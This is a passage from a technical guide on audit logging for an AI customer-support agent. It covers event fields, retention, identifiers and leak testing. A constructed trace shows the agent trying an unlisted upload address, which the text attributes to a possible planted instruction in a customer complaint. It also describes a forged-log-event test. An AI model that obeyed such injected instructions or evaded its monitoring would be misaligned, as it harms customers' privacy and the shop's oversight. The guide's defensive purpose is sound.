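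Short retention can also destroy evidence of incidents that are discovered late. OpenAI took at least 44 days to learn that its agents had accessed the Medicare portal, so a store that deleted payload after 30 days would already have lost the evidence. The shop can reduce this risk by copying a run's payload to the incident file when something triggers an alert, such as a blocked connection followed by a successful one. This would not help with an incident that triggered no alert, and the shop would need a stronger justification to keep every conversation longer in case such an incident occurred.

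Article 4a of the Omnibus concerns bias in AI systems, but it is a useful model for the payload store. It allows companies to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The company must restrict and document access, prevent other parties from accessing the data, and delete it when the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If the shop applied similar conditions to complaints, it would open the text only if a comparison fact could not answer an investigator's question.

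## One agent run recorded from start to finish

A record of the 40-euro refund needs about ten events from three programs: the authorization server (`auth`), the shop's own software (`app`) and the sandbox's supervisor (`sup`). The record below is an invented example. In this version, after paying the refund, the agent also tries to contact an address that its network policy does not list.

```
CONSTRUCTED EXAMPLE: order 8812, 6 October 2026, times in UTC
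trace=5b8e on every event, delegation=A-17 from auth-2 onwards

auth-1  14:02:03  identity_verified    principal=support-department

agent=support-agent

token_id=t-4471 result=accepted
auth-2  14:02:03  delegation_issued    parent=grant-A expires=14:15:00

scope=order:read,refund:create
app-1   14:03:20  order_read           call=c1 order=8812

belongs_to_customer=yes result=ok
app-2   14:05:11  refund_proposed      call=c2 order=8812 amount=40
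app-3   14:05:12  approval_required    call=c2 decision=7c1e limit=25

policy=refunds-31 rule=over_limit
app-4   14:06:50  approval_given       call=c2 approver=staff-204

decided_by=person scope=this_refund
sup-1   14:07:03  credential_injected  request=c41d version=12

credential=payments/refund-key
app-5   14:07:04  refund_sent          call=c2 request=c41d status=201

payment=p-6620
sup-2   14:09:41  connection_denied    program=/usr/bin/curl

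destination=upload.example.net:443

reason=no_matching_policy
app-6   14:10:02  run_closed           result=refunded

events=auth:2,app:6,sup:2
```

Grant A is the department's standing permission to answer customers, and A-17 is a narrower delegation for this run. Staff number 204 is Maria. The supervisor has no information about delegations, so the shop starts a new sandbox for each run, and the shop's collector adds the trace and delegation to the supervisor's events. OpenShell would need extra development to produce the `credential_injected` event.

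### What each event may contain

The shop records the events above in its facts store. It keeps encrypted payloads in a separate restricted store for 30 days, and some values should not be kept in either store.

| Event | Always in the facts store | Only in the restricted store | In neither store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity verified | Principal, agent, issuer, audience, token identifier, expiry, result | Details of a failed login | Access token, password |
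| Delegation issued | Delegation and its parent, scope, expiry | Free-text description of the task | Signing key |
| Order read | Order number, whether it belongs to the customer, result | Order details, customer's name and address | Database connection string |
| Refund proposed | Call, order number, amount | Complaint, model's input and output, any note to the refund | Card number, any token in the complaint |
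| Approval required | Decision identifier, policy version, rule, amount, limit | Other inputs to the rule, such as a fraud rating | Token sent with the policy query |
| Approval given | Approver, person or saved rule, scope, time | What Maria saw, any comment she wrote | Her session cookie |
| Credential injected | Credential identifier and version, destination, outcome | Full web address of the request | The key |
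| Refund sent | Request, payment reference, status | Payment service's full response or error message | Card or bank details |
| Connection denied | Program, destination, reason | Command line, model's input before the attempt | Passwords in the command |
| Run closed | Result, number of events from each program | Final reply to the customer | Copy of the environment variables |
| Restricted store opened | Reader, approver, case number, items, time | Search terms | Nothing further |

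SEI, a software research institute at Carnegie Mellon University, grades information in a similar way. Some information can go into any log, some can go only into a log that particular administrators can read, and passwords should not go into any log. SEI allows card numbers in logs if they are encrypted. The shop's table is stricter because nobody needs a card number to investigate this refund.

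The *Logging Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, is an outside check on the table's last column. It lists data that developers should usually remove, mask, hash or encrypt before logging, including access tokens, passwords, encryption keys, database connection strings, session identifiers, and bank or card details. In the table, none of these go into either store. AWS's *Logging best practices* has a nearly identical list, so its agreement with OWASP's is not independent confirmation.

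The shop's design also has a weak point under the OWASP list, which includes sensitive personal data such as health information. Ana's complaint might mention a hospital stay. The table puts the complaint in the restricted store, where encryption would satisfy the list, but removing the sentence about the stay would be better. The list also includes source code, which hardly matters for refunds. But Jonas's coding agent reads source code all day, so its prompts would need the same protection as the complaint.

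OWASP suggests special treatment for some less sensitive data, including file paths and internal network names. The shop has to accept some exposure here, because an entry for a denied connection is of little use without the destination.

Another OWASP project, the *Agent Observability Standard*, treats payload differently. It is still in progress and is developing a common format for agent records. The sample events in its *AOS tracing with OCSF* contain the tool's arguments and a "reasoning" field. The sample argument is a database query with a question mark in place of the customer number, so it reveals nothing about the customer. But a refund tool's arguments might include the model's note about a hospital stay. The samples also name the agent as the user and have no field for the principal. A shop that adopted this format would have to add the principal and move the arguments and reasoning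 to the restricted store.

AWS also wants a "decision rationale" in every entry. For the approval, `rule=over_limit` is enough. The model's own explanation is payload, even if it is one sentence long.

Logging a whole object is the easiest way to break the table's rules. The order lookup returns Ana's address along with the order number, so a developer who logs the complete result will put both in the facts store. The UK Home Office's *Securing application logging* warns against this, because people who can search a log may have no legal right to see the personal data in it.

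### How identifiers join the events

OWASP recommends an *interaction identifier*, which the application attaches to all events from one interaction so that nobody has to reconstruct the connection later. The trace identifier does this for the refund, and narrower identifiers connect parts of the run:

| Identifier | What it connects |
|---|---|
| `trace=5b8e` | All ten events |
| `delegation=A-17` | Everything under this delegation and, through its parent, grant A |
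| `call=c2` | The proposal, the rule, Maria's approval and the payment |
| `decision=7c1e` | The shop's event and OPA's own log entry |
| `request=c41d` | The injected key and the payment |
| `token_id=t-4471` | Other uses of the same access token |

No single program needs every identifier. The supervisor has only the request's identifier, while the shop's software has both the request's and the call's, so `app-5` connects the key to Maria's approval.

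Timestamps are less reliable for this purpose. If the supervisor's clock were two seconds fast, the record would show the key being added after the payment. OWASP's *Implement Security Logging and Monitoring* recommends synchronizing clocks. If the clocks still drift, the shared request identifier links the two events.

### How a failure or a missing event appears

If the payment service rejects the refund, `app-5` still appears, with an error status and no payment reference. After a timeout, the event should contain `result=unknown`, because the service may have paid before the connection failed. The shop then has to check with the payment service before it tries again, because a second payment could bring Ana's total to 80 euros.

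Suppose instead that the record contains these two events with nothing between them:

```
app-3  14:05:12  approval_required  call=c2
app-5  14:07:04  refund_sent        call=c2 status=201
```

The number 4 is missing, which suggests that an event was lost. If the software had paid without waiting for approval, the payment would have been numbered `app-4`. The gap therefore helps an investigator tell a lost approval record from an approval that never happened. It does not prove that the missing event was an approval, and faulty software could have skipped a number.

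Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* describes a similar counter in Agent Mesh, a platform for running agents. It numbers events across a whole process and restarts when the process does, so each event also includes a random process identifier. If one process handles many refunds, a gap in the numbers shows that an event is missing but not which refund it belonged to. The shop's numbers restart with each run, so a gap there identifies the refund. But if every event from a run disappeared, only the process-wide counter would show the loss, so the shop should keep both.

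The final event lists how many events to expect from each program. The shop's software has to get the totals from the other two programs before it closes the run, or the loss of `sup-2` would go unnoticed. If the run has no final event, the software may have crashed, or logging may have stopped.

Operators can also stop logging on purpose. In Agent Mesh, a setting turns off the audit log while the agent keeps working under the same access rules. Agent Mesh also logs a denied tool call as a warning but a permitted one only as a debugging message, so a filter that drops debugging messages would remove the evidence that a rule allowed the call. OWASP advises developers to record when logging starts, stops or pauses, and to make it impossible to turn off logging for events that the company needs for compliance.

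OWASP also advises that a logging failure should not stop the application. This is sensible for looking up an order, but for a refund the shop could still hold the payment until `refund_proposed`, `approval_required` and `approval_given` are in durable storage, while the agent continues its other work.

### Testing the record with four questions

**Who authorized the refund?** `app-4` records that a person, staff number 204, made the decision, and that it covered this refund only. `auth-2` links the agent's authority to grant A, and `auth-1` lists the support department as the principal. An investigator needs the staff list to find Maria's name, but does not need the complaint.

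The separate delegation event matters because the token may not contain the whole chain. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar payment, in which an agent with a $1,500 limit charges $847 for a flight. In the sources they reviewed, they found no standard mechanism for passing the delegation from the user to the paying agent, or for withdrawing the agent's authority if the user cancels midway.

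**Which rule required approval?** The rule `over_limit` in version `refunds-31` required approval because the amount was 40 and the limit was 25 euros. `app-3` records the rule, version and limit, and `app-2` records the amount.

**Which credential did the agent use?** `sup-1` gives the key's identifier and version, and `app-5` shows that the payment service accepted the request with the same identifier. Neither event contains the key. Only the supervisor can provide this information because the agent never held the key.

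**Why did the agent try the unlisted address?** `sup-2` shows that `curl` tried to reach upload.example.net two minutes and 37 seconds after the refund and that no policy allowed the connection, but it does not show the reason for the attempt. The complaint might have contained a planted instruction to upload the order details. The model might have taken the address from a legitimate document, or a script that the agent ran might have opened the connection without any request from the model.

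Lejeail and Mooney ran into the same limitation at Datadog, where application logs could record an agent's final call without the prompt, retrieved content or tool result that led to it.

The shop can narrow down the cause without storing the text among the facts. When the supervisor blocks an address, the software could search for that address in everything the model had received and record only the source, such as `found_in=customer_message`. This is a comparison fact like those Xu and colleagues tested. If the search finds nothing, the investigator should look at the scripts the agent ran. The search would miss an address that an attacker had encoded or split into pieces, and finding the address in the complaint would not prove that the model had obeyed the complaint.

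The investigator therefore has good reason to open the restricted store for this question. The most useful items are the model's input from before 14:09:41 and the command line. Even with both, the investigator can only infer the cause.

### Who may open the restricted store

Only investigators assigned to a case should be able to open the payload of a run, and a second person should approve the request. Developers can usually fix faults with the facts or invented data. Maria should not have access either, because her own approval may be under investigation. For urgent cases at night, the shop could let an investigator open the payload alone and require a review the next morning.

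The support agent must not have access, or a customer might persuade it to read out someone else's complaint. An AI system that helps with investigations counts as a reader too. If it uses an outside model, the model's provider also receives a copy of each item the system opens.

Each opening produces an event in the facts store:

```
CONSTRUCTED EXAMPLE
15:20:08  payload_opened  trace=5b8e reader=staff-031
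                          approved_by=staff-009 case=INC-52
                          items=model_input_3,command_1
```

OWASP recommends recording and monitoring all access to logs and reviewing reading privileges periodically. If Ana's hospital stay became known outside the shop, the shop would need the restricted store's access records to find out who had read her complaint. The refund's events would not show this, because they end when the run closes. Access records may also reveal misuse, such as one person reading 200 complaints for a case that concerns a single order.

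The store should write the event before it shows the text, and the reader must not be able to change or delete the event. Refused attempts and exports also need events, since an exported file is a new copy outside the store's controls. The event should give a case number instead of a free-text reason, because a reason such as "check whether Ana was really in hospital" would put Ana's health data in the facts store.

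Keeping the stores separate takes extra work if the shop's software sends everything through one stream. Agent Mesh, for example, mixes its audit events with ordinary operational logs and leaves access control to the receiving system, so a company using it has to separate the events at the collector or restrict access to them in that system.

### Testing for leaks from input to backup

A table of permitted fields shows what the developers intended. To find out what the system does, the shop can run a refund for an invented customer and search for her data afterwards. The test data should include:

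- a fake access token
- a fake customer record with a name, an address and a card number in a valid format
- a fact in ordinary language, such as "I was in hospital after a knee operation".

*AgentLeak* uses a similar mixture of unique markers, realistic fake numbers and plain facts, because each tests a different means of detection.

As with the canaries, the shop should put a different token in each of the complaint, the result of the order lookup and a configuration file the agent can read. In *Keeping Secrets Out of Logs*, Reyes lists six common causes of leaks: direct logging, oversized objects that contain secrets, configuration changes, secrets embedded in other values, telemetry and user input. To cover more of these, the shop can also put a token in a web address and repeat the test with debugging turned on.

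The shop should test failures as well as a successful refund, because error messages often contain text that a normal run never logs. It should make the payment service reject a request, make the policy engine unavailable and stop the software halfway through a run. One test complaint should include a line break followed by a forged `approval_given` event. If the forgery appears as a separate event, customers can add false events to the record. Solace recommends the JSON format to prevent this, because its software then escapes characters such as line breaks.

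The search has to cover both stores, the supervisor's and container's logs, session transcripts, collector queues, error-tracking services, alert emails, the SIEM, the tracing vendor, exports and backups. Compressed or encrypted backups have to be restored first. The search should also look for common encodings of the token and for parts of it, since software may cut off long values. The expected results are:

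| Test value | Facts store | Restricted store | All other copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | Present | Present | Present where the system keeps events |
| Fake tokens | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Fake card number | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Fake name and address | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Hospital stay | Absent | Present, unless redaction removes it | Absent |

The trace identifier is a control for the search: if the search cannot find it in a backup of the facts store, failing to find the tokens there does not show that they are absent. Session transcripts will probably fail the test because they contain the conversation. If they do, the shop has to give them the same protection as the restricted store or delete them. The shop cannot search the model provider's logs, so for those it can only watch for someone using a canary.

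Searching for exact values can miss most leaks. When *AgentLeak* compared methods on 1,000 labelled pieces of agent traces, a search for unique markers found 8% of the leaks. Adding patterns for numbers such as card numbers raised this to 18%, and adding a language model as a judge raised it to 93%. Most leaks were paraphrases, such as saying that a patient was being treated for diabetes rather than giving the diagnosis code. The models in the test date from 2024, so the proportions may differ for newer ones.

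For the refund, a paraphrase is most likely in text that the model writes. If the model adds the note "customer recovering from surgery" to the refund, and the payment service repeats the note in an error message, a search for "knee operation" won't find it. A person or a second model has to read the free-text fields. Because the customer is invented, the shop can send this text to an outside model without exposing anyone. The combined method in *AgentLeak* also flagged 4.8% of harmless pieces, so checking 1,000 harmless pieces would produce about 48 false alarms.

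OWASP suggests labelling testers' activity in the log and advises against leaving it out. The shop should label the run as a test, but the redaction software must not have access to the label, or it might treat the test differently from a real refund.

The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes the agent, a tool, a logging setting or a vendor. It should also repeat the search after 30 days, when the invented customer's complaint should be gone from the restricted store and its backups. OWASP's retention limits also cover temporary debugging logs, backups and extracted copies, so any file an investigator exported on the first day should be gone too.
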